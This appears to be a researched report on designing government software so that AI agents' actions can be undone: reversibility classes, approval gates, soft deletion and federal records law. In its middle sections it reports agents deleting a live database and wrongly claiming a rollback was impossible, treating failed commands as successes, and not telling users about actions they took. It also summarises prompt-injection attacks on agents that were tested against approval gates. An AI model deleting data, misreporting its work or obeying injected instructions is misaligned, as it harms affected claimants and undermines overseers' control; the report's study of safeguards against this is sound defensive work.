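# Reversible-by-design engineering for public administration software

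## What reversible design means and why government software needs it

Reversible design means building software so that an agency can undo an action, compensate for its effects, or keep those effects small enough to repair. Ordinary office software already has some of this, such as undo buttons and trash folders. Government software needs more of it, because a change to a government record usually changes something in a person's life. A payment stops when a benefits office marks a case as closed, and a restaurant may have to shut the same evening a licensing office marks its permit as revoked.

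Until recently, officials made such changes themselves or approved the rules that a fixed program followed. Agencies now want to give some of this work to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions through software tools, such as changing records or sending messages. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes a person setting the goal and the boundaries and leaving the individual steps to the system. In June 2026, the chief AI officer of the US Social Security Administration said the agency considers the technology ready for "mission use" if it comes with strong governance and continuous testing, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet.

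### What an agent does to a case

For a monthly benefit, a manager might give the agent a set of tools and a goal, such as reviewing the cases of people who may have moved abroad. Each tool is a defined operation on another system, such as "look up travel record" or "close case". The agent opens a case, reads the file, compares it with the rules in its instructions and picks a tool. If it picks "close case", the tool writes a new status and an end date into the system of record, the database the agency treats as the authoritative account of a person, case or payment. The agent then opens the next case.

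At that moment nothing has happened to the recipient, but other systems read the system of record. The payment system leaves the person off its next payment file, the mail system prints a notice, and another agency that gives free school meals to recipients' children may drop the family from its list. Changing one field therefore has several effects, and some are external effects, meaning consequences outside the systems the agency controls.

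The AI model proposes a call and the surrounding software carries it out, so the model never accesses the database directly. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, call this software the harness, which includes the tools, permissions, logs and checks between a model and the world. Most of the work in reversible design goes into the harness and the databases behind it. This helps buyers because an agency can specify and test those parts without understanding the model.

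Suppose an agency pays 1,000,000 people $1,500 a month. One night its agent misapplies a rule and ends 40,000 cases that should have stayed open, which is 4 percent of the caseload and $60 million in monthly payments. If the agent works for eight hours, it closes a case every 0.72 seconds. When staff arrive in the morning, nobody has missed a payment yet, and whether anybody will depends largely on how the agency built its software.

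### Restoration, compensation and containment

Restoration returns the affected data to exactly the state it had before the action. For example, a clerk types a new address into the wrong person's file, notices a minute later and puts the old address back. No letter has gone out and no other office has read the file, so the mistake has no lasting effect.

That example is easy because it meets all the conditions for exact restoration. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever makes the repair must already have the power to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. As Waghmare and Sufi point out, an audit log can meet at most the first condition, and many logs fail even that one. A line that reads "case closed, 02:14" does not contain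 the monthly amount, the deductions or the bank account that the closure may have overwritten.

Restoring an earlier version can also erase legitimate changes made since. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when an agent edits a file, a colleague then makes legitimate changes, and someone restores the saved original. The colleague's work was lost. A merge procedure kept both sets of edits where they were in separate paragraphs and waited for a decision where they overlapped. The benefits agency faces the same risk on a much larger scale. If it reloaded the whole database at noon from the previous evening's copy, the 40,000 cases would reopen, but every birth, death and change of address that staff had entered that morning would disappear.

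Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. If a city sends a parking fine to the wrong driver, who pays it, the city can later refund the money and send a corrected notice. Both the fine and the refund stay in the books. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a system for agents that operate ordinary screen applications, gives the example of a cancellation message sent after a wrong notification. The system's rollback screen also marks the effects that the software cannot offset automatically, so that users don't assume "undo" has reversed everything. Even a driver who gets a full refund may have been short of the money for a few weeks, and Waghmare and Sufi caution that an action that someone can compensate may still cause serious harm before the compensation arrives.

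Containment limits how many people, records or dollars an action can reach before someone can stop it. If a licensing office lets its staff cancel at most 50 permits in one operation, a badly chosen filter cancels the permits of 50 restaurants and leaves the other 5,000 unaffected. The 50 still need restoration or compensation, but staff can handle that in a morning. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early design for running AI-generated actions safely, proposed "damage confinement" as the fallback for actions that can't be undone. Its example was an assistant allowed to read email but not send it. If the benefits agency had capped its agent at 500 closures a night, the error would have put $750,000 of monthly payments at risk instead of $60 million.

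### Technical, legal and practical undo

People use "undone" for quite different results, and a vendor who promises it may mean only the cheapest one.

Technical undo restores the data, so the agency reopens the 40,000 cases and every field matches what it held the evening before. Legal undo means that someone with the authority to do so has annulled or withdrawn the decision. If the letters have already gone out, 40,000 people hold a formal notice that their benefit has ended, probably with a deadline for appeal, and changing a database field does not by itself withdraw that notice. How an agency must withdraw a notice varies by country. A decision can also be undone legally but not technically, as when a tribunal annuls it but the case stays closed because nobody has entered the ruling in the software.

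Practical undo means that the person is as well off as before. A recipient whose $1,500 payment doesn't arrive in the first week of the month may pay a late fee on the rent or borrow at a high interest rate. A back payment in the third week fully repairs the error technically and legally, but still leaves that person poorer. Software can do the least about this kind of undo, and can help only by completing the technical and legal undo before the money is due.

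British child benefit offers a real case of the gap, though it involved a data match rather than an AI agent. The tax authority, HMRC, used travel records to look for claimants who had left the country, and opened 23,794 enquiries in its first rollout, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). HMRC suspended payments to more than 8,000 eligible claimants without warning, according to the audit office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. It stopped opening new enquiries in October 2025, and by the end of December it had resumed payments to 17,048 of the claimants, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). Reactivating a suspended payment is a tiny database change, but finding out which payments to reactivate evidently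 took more work, and HMRC handled over 22,500 calls from claimants along the way. The benefits agency in the example would have 40,000 cases to sort out, from a much smaller caseload than the 6.9 million families who receive child benefit.

### Who relies on undo

The recipient needs the money on time and a letter correcting the earlier one. The agency has to know which 40,000 cases to reopen and which others were correctly closed that night.

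When an agency restores data after an error, it should also keep the record of the error that auditors want. If the restoration removes every trace of the error, nobody can later establish what went wrong or how many people it affected.

Courts depend on stored data. A judge may order an agency to put a person back in the position she held before the decision. To comply, the agency has to find out what that position was, including the amount, the deductions, and which members of the household counted. If closing the case overwrote those fields and no copy exists, the agency has to piece them together from old letters and bank statements, and the person it wronged may have to supply the evidence.

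A single log will not serve everyone who needs one. Shi and DiFranzo argue that auditors need to see permissions and the version of the policy in force, while an affected person may need only the action that concerned them, the authority claimed for it, the organization responsible and a way to get it corrected. They also examined 63 public papers and technical documents about agents to see which controls were clearly described. Records of what the agent did were clear in 37, recovery in 2, and a way for people to challenge an action in 1. Builders may well have recovery tools that they do not describe in public, so the count is weak evidence of how common such tools are. But Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, and a buyer who reads them will learn a lot about logging but almost nothing about how mistakes are repaired.

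### Why agents make the problem harder

Officials also make mistakes, but they work slowly enough that others can notice. A caseworker who spent ten minutes on each case would need more than 6,600 hours, or nearly four years of work, to close 40,000 cases. If the decisions were wrong, recipients would start to call in the first month, and a supervisor would ask questions. An agent can close the same number overnight. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* to the Australian government's technical standard for AI lists greater scale and speed among the benefits of agents for high-volume services. That speed also multiplies errors, and *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies in four other countries, warns that it can outpace the people monitoring the agent.

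Conventional batch programs are also fast, and the child benefit episode did not involve AI. But a batch program applies a faulty rule the same way in every case, so a programmer who finds the fault can usually write a query that lists everyone affected. An AI agent may close one case because of a travel record and the next because it misread a letter, and give a plausible reason for each. The agency may then have to review the closures one at a time.

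An agent that works through an official's account can also do whatever that official is allowed to do. Agencies often set those permissions generously because they assume that a person who can close any case will close only a few dozen a day. They never wrote that limit down because people couldn't work fast enough to exceed it.

In *Remediation*, Vanlightly argues that recovery should rest on systems outside the agent, because the faults that cause the damage also spoil the repair. One coding agent deleted a company's live database and told its user that a rollback was impossible; the user tried it anyway and got the data back. Another lost a user's files after treating a failed command as a success, and could not reverse what it had done because it was wrong about what was on the disk. Agents have become much more capable since those incidents, but one that has misunderstood a benefit rule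 is still likely to misunderstand it again when someone asks it to check its own closures.

### Approving beforehand or repairing afterwards

An agency can have a person approve each action before a software agent takes it, or let the agent act and repair the mistakes. Patil and colleagues favor repair because people find it hard to judge a proposed action, particularly when it is written as code, and much easier to judge a result they can see. They propose letting the agent act, providing a way to undo its actions, and restricting those that can't be undone. They acknowledge that keeping earlier versions of everything takes storage and computing power, and that some risks remain unacceptable. For example, a user might tolerate a pizza delivered to the wrong address but refuse to give the agent access to a bank account.

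Shi and DiFranzo write that a checkpoint that comes after a payment, a message or a change to a record "records consent too late". Yet they do not want to require approval for every action, because people who face constant requests get tired and start to click yes. They would concentrate human attention on actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, on cases of high uncertainty, and on actions that affect someone other than the person who delegated the task. In public administration, ending someone's benefit fits this description well.

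Staff cuts, however, make human review harder to sustain. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reported that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture said the department no longer has the resources to keep a human in the loop. He would let agents run alone only with minimal privileges and sound risk management. At the same event, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection favored keeping a human in the loop. The workload supports the official's view. Reviewing 40,000 closures at three minutes each takes 2,000 hours, and a reviewer who spends less than three minutes on a closure is probably not checking it properly.

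Waghmare and Sufi roughly measured the approval burden by replaying recorded agent runs against a gate that requests human approval for any action it cannot class as read-only or exactly restorable. Across 1,209 runs without attacks, the gate would have made 1,904 requests, or about 1.6 per run. Saving the earlier state first, so that more actions would count as restorable, removed only one of those requests. The simulation gave credit only for saved copies of certain private files, so a benefits database with good version history might do better. Still, the result suggests that an undo feature alone will not make most approvals unnecessary.

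Australia has chosen a middle course, letting agents run while people watch. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced in June that authorized staff must be able to monitor an agent in real time, step in, and pause or stop it. But if an agent closes a case every 0.72 seconds, more than 800 cases will close in the ten minutes a supervisor might need to notice a problem and stop the agent.

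The agency in the example would probably do better to have a person decide at a later step than the closing of each case. Until the letters leave and the payment file goes to the bank, a closure is only a change in the agency's own data, which it can undo if it has kept the earlier state. The agency could hold the night's letters until mid-morning and have someone compare the payment file with last month's before releasing it. That person would see that 40,000 names were missing while there was still time to pay them.

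## Sorting an agent's actions by whether they can be undone

Before an agency decides what its agent may do alone, it needs a list of everything the agent can do. The list gives each tool and every effect of a successful call to it, including effects on other systems that read the same data. For each effect, staff write down who could reverse it, how, within what time and at what cost. The agency then classes the whole call by the effect that is hardest to undo. For example, "Close case" changes a status field that a clerk can reset in seconds, but it also leads to a printed notice and a missed payment, so the agency has to class the call by those two effects.

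A vendor can say which fields a tool writes, but only the payments team knows when the payment file leaves for the bank, and only the mail room knows whether anyone can still pull a letter out of the print queue. A vendor that fills in the list without asking them will probably miss the worst effects.

The list should also show whether the agent can safely repeat a call and how to check whether it took effect. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) argues that a single scale from reversible to irreversible leaves out too much. For example, deleting a record twice has the same effect as deleting it once, but adding $100 to a balance twice adds $200. If a payment call times out, an agent that tries again may pay twice, and one that reverses the payment to be safe may take back money that was never sent.

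### Five classes

Waghmare and Sufi propose a five-level scale. The second level, R1, is based on their three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, it can be written back without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Act alone |
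| R1, restorable | Writing back the earlier state, under the three conditions | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort; includes changes to access rights and availability | Ask every time |
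| R4, irreversible | No remedy exists, as with disclosed information or data destroyed for good | Never act alone |

An R4 action can still go ahead if a person authorizes it. Any call the software does not recognize counts as R4. The classes are valid only if the tool works as intended, and they do not measure how much harm an action does. Closing one case and closing 40,000 can fall in the same class, so an agency needs separate limits on volume.

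### Six actions of a benefits agent

Suppose the benefits agency keeps every earlier version of its case records. It either sends letters, payment orders and data files as soon as the agent creates them or holds them until 10 a.m. The agent may edit case records and withdraw letters, but only finance staff may cancel a payment order and only a data officer may stop a data transfer.

| Action | Worst effect | Reversal during the hold, and its cost | Class without a hold | Class with a hold |
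|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a case file | None, if the contents stay inside the agency | None needed | R0 | R0 |
| Edit an address | A stranger opens a letter about the claimant | The agent writes back the old address, in seconds | R4 | R1 |
| End a case | The claimant gets a notice and misses a payment | The agent reopens the case and withdraws the notice, in seconds | R4 | R1 |
| Send a notice | The claimant reads it and acts on it | The agent withdraws it from the print queue, in seconds | R4 | R1 |
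| Issue a payment | The money reaches someone who cannot repay it | Finance staff cancel the order, in minutes | R3 or R4, depending on the payment method | R3 |
| Share data with another agency | The other agency acts on wrong or private data | The data officer stops the transfer, in minutes | R4 | R3 |

The agent and its tools are the same in both columns; only the agency's schedule differs. An R1 rating that depends on a hold expires at 10 a.m., and the hold only delays the damage unless someone checks the night's work before then. The inventory should therefore give the deadline and name the person who does the check.

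Waghmare and Sufi rate an action by what the acting account can recover with the powers it already has. This explains the two R3 ratings in the last column, even though a finance clerk can cancel a payment order almost as easily as the agent can withdraw a letter. An agency that keeps its agent out of the payment queue therefore gets a worse class for payments, even though it has become safer, and it should accept the R3 rather than give the agent access.

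The scale has a weakness when applied to closing a case. Waghmare and Sufi put the deliberate delivery of information to outsiders in R4, but they class a change that merely triggers a notification by whether someone can reverse the change. An agency following that convention could ignore the letter that follows a closure. A benefits agency should count the letter, because it may start an appeal deadline and the claimant may make decisions based on it.

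### When the same tool changes class

The arguments, or details, that an agent passes to a tool can also change the action's class. An "update record" tool might correct a misspelled street or replace the bank account that receives the benefit. If a "close case" tool has a preview option, a call that uses it may only list the cases it would close, which makes that call R0.

Waghmare and Sufi classify each tool by its broadest effect, then use written rules to lower the class for narrow, recognizable forms of call. If no rule fits or an argument is missing, the higher class stands. A rule must describe what makes the call safe, because the absence of an alarming word is weak evidence of safety. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data.

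An agency can also lower an action's class because of how its systems are set up, if it records the reason. When the reason is a saved copy, the software must confirm the copy before the action runs, or the original class applies. A saved copy of a case file covers only that file, so it cannot justify a lower class for a payment triggered by editing the file. No setting can lower the class of a disclosure if the action still discloses information.

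An action's rating also depends on what the agent did earlier in the session. In Waghmare and Sufi's software, once an agent has read data, any later call that could carry data out rises to R4 unless the agency has approved every destination. An agent that has read a claimant's medical file would need permission to look something up on an unapproved website, although a web lookup seems harmless by itself.

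### Labels that come with the tools

Tools that an agency buys may already carry labels that help sort their actions. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI applications to programs, called servers, that offer tools. According to a blog post by the project behind the standard (Model Context Protocol, 2026), developers can give a tool four yes-or-no labels: whether it only reads, whether it can destroy something, whether an agent can safely repeat a call, and whether it deals with outside parties. A tool without labels is treated as the worst case on all four. Applications should rely on the labels only if they come from a trusted server, because the labels enforce nothing and a tool labeled read-only can still delete files.

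None of the four labels shows who can undo an action, how, or until when. Waghmare and Sufi cataloged 536 tools on 20 servers and gave each tool a class. They could compare 481 of these with the built-in labels, and the labels implied a different class for 118, about a quarter. Under the labels, 20 tools would have run without approval where the catalog required it, and 41 would have needed approval where the catalog did not require it. The labels cannot mark a tool as compensable, so all 13 compensable tools in the comparison were classed differently.

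Many developers leave out the labels. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from the official MCP listing. Of these, 195 started, and they offered 2,766 tools. Of those tools, 58.8 percent had no safety labels, and each server had labels on either all of its tools or none. Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 tools on remote servers and found at least one label on 74 percent. However, one publisher supplied 45 percent of the surveyed tools and labeled all of them. Without that publisher, the share drops to 52.8 percent.

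Labels also have little effect on the applications that run agents. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the code of 41 applications and developer toolkits and found that in 39, a destructive label made no difference to whether a person had to approve the call. They also estimate that 70 percent of destructive tools (plausible range 43 to 88 percent) have neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step of their own.

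A government agency that writes and runs its own servers can trust its own labels, but it would still need a separate inventory to record the deadlines, costs and powers that the four labels leave out. It would also have to check that its agent software acts on the classes in that inventory.

### Checking a class by trying the undo

Careful people can disagree about a tool's class. Sufi reviewed 150 tools from the catalog, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed, and rated 148 of them. His ratings matched the catalog for 75, were higher for 67 and lower for 6. He disagreed most about the 31 tools listed as R1, agreeing on one and putting the other 30 in a higher class. He was the only reviewer and a coauthor of the study, so the figures do not establish which set of ratings is right. R1 lets an agent change records without asking, so an agency should have more than one person's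 opinion before using that class.

Performing an action on test data, undoing it and inspecting the result gives better evidence. Waghmare and Sufi did this with six tools for Git, which keeps versions of files, and SQLite, a small database program. They ran each of 16 scenarios on two sets of test data. In the ordinary case, Git's documented undo for saving a new version worked. When the user was halfway through merging two lines of work, the undo restored the files but lost the record that a merge was under way. When a colleague had saved a version after the agent's, it removed the colleague's version from the current history and left the agent's in place.

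The database tests show that an undo can return a database to its starting state and still destroy someone else's work. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with the new row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. A safer procedure left the table alone when it found the new row. For changes to existing rows, saving the old values allowed an exact repair as long as nobody had since changed the same row.

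In the text-file experiments, restoring the saved original erased a colleague's work. The experiments also included a cautious rule against undoing the agent's edit in any file that someone had since changed. This rule preserved the later work but left the agent's error in place.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens when an agent closes a browser tab containing an unsaved form. Reopening the tab restored plain text in the Chromium and Firefox setups but not in Safari, and it did not restore text from a richer editor in any of them. An agency whose agent fills in web forms therefore has to test its own forms and browsers. All these tests used small, artificial examples and made changes one at a time, so they do not show what happens when two people write at the same time or a server crashes during a repair.

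### What the classes do to approvals

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 949 recorded agent runs in which someone had planted malicious instructions in material the agent read. The attack reached its goal in 47 runs, and they could identify the action responsible in 29 of those. The approval gate, which lets only R0 and R1 actions pass, would have requested approval for all 29. A simpler rule, which requests approval whenever a tool writes something, would have requested it for 18.

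All 11 additional catches came from treating web lookups as a possible way for data to leave. When web lookups were counted as ordinary reading, the gate also caught only 18 attacks. So the study supports paying attention to where data can go, but it gives little reason to think that five classes stop more attacks than a read/write rule does.

The classes also did not save anyone work. On the harmless runs, the gate would have made 1,904 approval requests, nine more than the simpler rule. The runs all came from one early 2025 model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A replay also cannot show what an agent would have done after a refusal or how carefully people would have read the requests. An agency that adopts the classes to reduce its approval workload will need evidence from its own cases.

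### A simpler scale and a numerical one

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into those that change nothing, those that can be exactly reversed, those that can be compensated for, and those that are irreversible. It classes a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi would place it in R4. The compensable class seems fine for a reminder about office hours, but the agency should use R4 for a notice that ends a benefit, since the correction may arrive after the claimant has borrowed money or given up a flat.

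Zhai and colleagues also calculate the share of a task's tools that either change nothing or have an exact reverse. In the benefits example, only one of the six actions, reading a file, qualifies without a hold, and four qualify with it. The researchers tested agents on simulated tasks in which the user changed the instructions halfway through. With their repair method, the average quality score fell from 3.70 out of 5 when every tool qualified to 2.92 when only a quarter did. The score also fell, from 3.89 to 3.36, for agents that had the new instructions from the start, so part of the drop came from harder tasks. The share is useful for comparing two designs of the same system, but it gives a tool that runs once a year the same weight as one that runs every second.

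*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaces the classes with a score between 0 and 1. An expert records how each tool's effect could be reversed and expresses their confidence as a weight *w*. An exact reversal scores *w*. A reversal that works only under a condition, such as "before the payment file leaves", scores *w* while the condition holds and 0 afterwards. Compensation scores *w* × (1 − loss), where the loss is what the compensation fails to recover. Effects on outsiders and the use of something irreplaceable score 0. A sequence of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the software blocks anything below 0.80.

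If the agency's expert gave reopening a case a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, the score would be 0.855 and the agent could close cases on its own. With a loss of 0.20, the score would be 0.76 and the software would block every closure. The result here depends on one person's estimate of how bad a wrongly closed case is, even though the decimals look objective.

Kang and colleagues tried the method with six fairly small AI models acting as customer service agents for a simulated airline, shop and phone company. It raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. The clearest gains were at the airline, where four models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the shop, five of the six did worse, probably because the software refused returns and exchanges that customers had asked for. A government version could easily refuse a claimant who asks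 to close her own case because she has found a job.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. In one test, Kang and colleagues removed so much of the expert's information that the software blocked almost every change, and the score still rose by 0.087, about as much as with the full method (0.080). The task score also does not measure how much harm the blocks prevented.

### Fixed labels or a judgement at run time

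An agency could skip the inventory and have a second AI model judge each action as the agent proposes it. Kang and colleagues compared their fixed scores with a method of this kind. The fixed scores gave better task results for all six agents at the airline, but worse results in 10 of the 12 combinations at the shop and the phone company. The comparison is rough because many of the gaps were small and the researchers had adapted the judging method from earlier work.

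Fixed labels suit an agency with a few dozen tools whose effects its staff know. The same call always gets the same class, an auditor can look up the rule that applied at a given time, and a sentence hidden in a claimant's letter cannot lower the class. Fixed labels work badly for tools that accept free text, such as a database query or an email, because the effect depends on what the agent writes. For these tools, a judging model can detect that a routine reply contains somebody else's medical details. A sensible way to combine the two methods is to let the judging model raise a class but never lower it.

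Telling an agent that an action can be undone may also make it less careful. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports that agents working from incomplete tool results acted more readily when the action was reversible. In one version of the test, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user about it in at most half of the runs in which they did so. Under the R1 rule, "act, then notify", the surrounding software must therefore send the notification, because the agent may not mention what it did.

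## Deleting government data so that it can be recovered

Closing a case changes only a few fields, but deleting its file destroys the earlier state needed for any exact repair. Agencies can avoid this loss with soft deletion, which marks a record as deleted and hides it but keeps the data.

### How soft deletion works

Suppose the benefits agency's agent is clearing out duplicate files and calls a "delete case" tool. The tool leaves the case's row in place and fills in extra columns with the time of deletion, the account that requested it, and a batch number shared by everything deleted in the same operation.

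Staff and ordinary programs read the table through a view, a stored query that behaves like a table and returns only the rows with no deletion time. When the tool fills in that time, the case disappears from search screens, reports and the payment run. To restore it, an authorized employee empties the deletion columns, and the case reappears with every field as it was. The employee can use the batch number to restore one night's deletions without also restoring cases that someone else deleted for good reason.

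When the recovery period ends, a scheduled job purges the case by permanently removing its rows. On the five-class scale, marking a case as deleted is R1 as long as nobody outside the agency has acted on its disappearance, and purging it is R4. The agent therefore needs permission to mark cases as deleted, but its account should not be able to delete rows, run the purge or shorten the recovery period.

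A 30-day recovery period can be too short for a monthly benefit. If the agent wrongly deletes a live case on January 2, the claimant misses the February 1 payment and may not call until February 10, 39 days after the deletion.

### Where soft deletion fails

The view protects only the programs that use it. An old payment program that reads the table directly will still find the deleted cases, and so will an agent that writes its own database queries. If a clerk has deleted a duplicate case, the claimant may get two payments. The agency can prevent this by letting only the recovery and purge tools read the table, or by having the database apply the filter to every query. A simple test is to delete a dummy case and look for it in every report and outgoing file.

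Uniqueness rules cause a different problem. A database normally rejects two rows with the same benefit number, and a row marked as deleted still holds its number. A woman whose file the agent deleted by mistake may apply again and be told that she is already registered, while the clerk's search finds no record of her. The agency can avoid this by applying the rule only to rows that are not marked as deleted. But if she registers again and someone restores the old file, she has two live files with the same number, so the restore tool has to detect the clash and refer both files to a person to merge.

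A case also has linked records in other tables, such as household members, deductions and a payment schedule. Many databases can remove linked rows automatically when the main row is deleted, but not when it is only marked as deleted, so the payment schedule might keep running for a case that nobody can see. The tool has to mark all the linked rows too, using the same batch number as the main row. Without that shared number, a later restore may also bring back the record of a child whom a caseworker removed from the household last year.

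Some designers move deleted rows to a separate archive table instead. Ordinary queries then cannot find them, and the benefit number can be reused. Restoring rows takes more work, though, and programmers have to update the archive whenever they change the main table, or the old rows will no longer fit. For a table that dozens of old programs read directly, the archive is probably the safer choice.

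Neither method protects against an administrator who bypasses the application and drops the whole table, because this deletes the hidden rows along with the visible ones. Something similar happened in February 2025 at a company that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies. According to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, the company fired twin brothers during an online meeting, and over several hours they deleted about 96 databases of government information. Many of the databases held files on freedom of information requests. The Justice Department alleged that about a minute after deleting one of the databases, one brother asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. The Record, relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote that some agencies permanently lost all requests from February 14 to 18. Deletion marks inside those databases would not have helped. An agent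 with an administrator's password could do the same damage, and the remedy is a backup that no administrator can erase.

### Deleted records that come back

Large systems often keep several copies of a database, called replicas, so that the service keeps running if one machine fails. Replicas make the final purge harder. Suppose replicas A and B delete the row for a case while replica C is offline. When C reconnects, the software finds the row on C but not on A or B. It cannot determine whether A and B deleted the row or never received it, so it may copy the row back to them.

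A tombstone prevents this. When A and B remove the case, they keep a small marker in its place with the time of the deletion. When C reconnects, the software compares the times and, because the deletion is newer than C's row, removes the row from C. A tombstone holds none of the case's contents, so unlike a soft-deleted row, it cannot be used to restore the case.

Tombstones take up space and slow down searches, so databases eventually discard them. Apache Cassandra, a widely used replicated database, keeps them for ten days by default. If the agency purges a case on March 1 and C stays offline until March 13, the other replicas may have discarded their tombstones, and C can reintroduce the case to them. Operators therefore need to synchronize all replicas within the ten days. If a replica has been offline longer, they should wipe it and rebuild it from the others.

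Copies at other agencies raise the same problem. If the school meals office receives a nightly file of new and changed cases, a purged case stops appearing in it, and the office may keep its old copy for years. The file therefore needs to include deletions too.

### What federal law requires agencies to keep

In the United States, records law determines how long a federal agency must keep a file, regardless of whether its software can restore deleted files. The U.S. Code's *Definition of records* covers recorded information in any form, including benefit case files, that an agency makes or receives in the course of public business and keeps, or should keep, as evidence of its activities or for the information itself.

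An agency may destroy such records only under the procedures in chapter 33 of the U.S. Code's *Public Printing and Documents*. The agency proposes a schedule, which lists types of records and how long it will keep each. The Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, publishes a notice, invites comments and may then approve the disposal, under the U.S. Code's *Lists and schedules of records to be submitted to the Archivist*. If the agency's own schedule and a government-wide one both cover a record, the shorter period applies. The agency may not destroy a record before its approved period ends, and under the Code of Federal Regulations' *How do agencies schedule temporary records?* it must dispose of the record once the period ends, with limited exceptions.

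The Code of Federal Regulations' *Unlawful or Accidental Removal, Defacing, Alteration, or Destruction of Records* (2009) counts accidental destruction as a violation. Unauthorized destruction includes disposing of a record before its retention period ends, or while it is subject to a freedom of information request or a litigation hold (an instruction to keep material that a lawsuit may need). The agency must promptly report the loss to the National Archives, describing the records, the exact circumstances, the new safeguards and any attempt to recover the records. Penalties for unlawful destruction include fines and imprisonment.

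An agency's duty to report unlawful deletion can begin before any data is gone. The U.S. Code's *Unlawful removal, destruction of records* requires the head of an agency to notify the Archivist of "actual, impending, or threatened" unlawful deletion. If an agent wrongly marks 40,000 live cases and a purge job is due to remove them in 30 days, the agency arguably must report an impending destruction, even if its staff could quickly restore every case. The statute does not mention deletion marks, so the agency should decide with its lawyers in advance when a mistaken mark must be reported.

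### A duty to keep and an ability to restore

A recovery feature can work perfectly and still not keep records for as long as the law requires. Suppose a retention schedule requires an agency to keep closed cases for three years, but its software purges deleted files after 30 days. If someone deletes a case in the first year, it will be permanently lost 30 days later, almost certainly in breach of the schedule.

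Nightly backups do not meet the legal requirements for federal recordkeeping. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Records Management* (2009) requires records to stay retrievable and usable for their whole retention period, and it prohibits agencies from using backups as their recordkeeping system. A recordkeeping system must also prevent unauthorized deletion, delete temporary records when they become eligible, and apply holds. A two-year-old backup tape might contain the missing case, but a clerk could not look it up there, and the tape would not enforce a hold placed last week.

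The purge job should therefore calculate the earliest date it may purge each record. This is the latest of three dates: the end of the recovery period, the end of the retention period and, if there has been a hold, the end of a short waiting period after its release. Under this rule, the live case that the agent deleted on January 2 would be kept for years, because its retention period has not started. The 30-day recovery period matters mainly for records close to the end of their retention period and for material that is not a record, such as a rough note that nobody else used.

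### Records made with AI

An agent also produces prompts, tool results, logs and saved copies of what it changed, and it is less clear which of these an agency must keep. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), sent to agencies on August 21, using an AI platform does not by itself create federal records. Whether the material is a record depends on what the agency does with it, such as relying on it for a decision, circulating it or adding it to an agency system. The question affects many people. Will (2026) reported in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that an official put the number of AI users across the government at over 3.4 million in May.

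The guidance lists five common uses of AI: answering research questions, summarizing documents, drafting, revising, and transcribing or summarizing meetings. None of them involves an agent that changes records, and the guidance on audit trails fits such an agent poorly. The National Archives says that an audit trail kept in an AI system is not necessarily a record, but becomes one if, for example, the agency captures it for an investigation. If an agent closes 40,000 cases overnight, the agency may capture the trail too late. An agency that considers the agent's logs non-records and keeps them for only two weeks will have deleted them before the first claimant calls about a closed case.

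There is a good argument that such logs are records from the start, because the agency relies on the agent's findings to end someone's benefit, and the same guidance requires agencies' policies to protect the rights of people affected by government action. The guidance does not settle the point and leaves each agency mainly responsible for deciding. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions effectively shield their decisions from oversight.

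Even material that counts as a record may be destroyed very soon. An agency may destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. It may destroy a "transitory" record, one needed for less than 180 days and not for a financial or legal obligation, once it no longer needs it. An agency could easily classify the agent's working files as intermediary and destroy them as soon as the case is updated, which is when someone might first need them to undo the update. Agencies would do better to give agent logs and saved earlier states their own retention schedule, one that keeps them long enough for claimants to complain and appeal.

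### The duty to delete

Keeping all data forever would be unlawful and often harmful, even though it would make recovery easy. A hidden case file still contains a medical history and a bank account number, which a thief could obtain by copying the table and a curious employee with the right permissions could read.

American law limits how long agencies can keep such files. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Implementing Disposition* (2009) lets an agency keep records past their destruction date only in special circumstances, and requires it to destroy them once those circumstances end. Any extension must also comply with the Privacy Act of 1974, which lets an agency hold information about individuals only if it is relevant and necessary to a purpose that a law or executive order requires. The Act lets people request corrections but gives them no general right to have a file erased, though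 a court can order early destruction.

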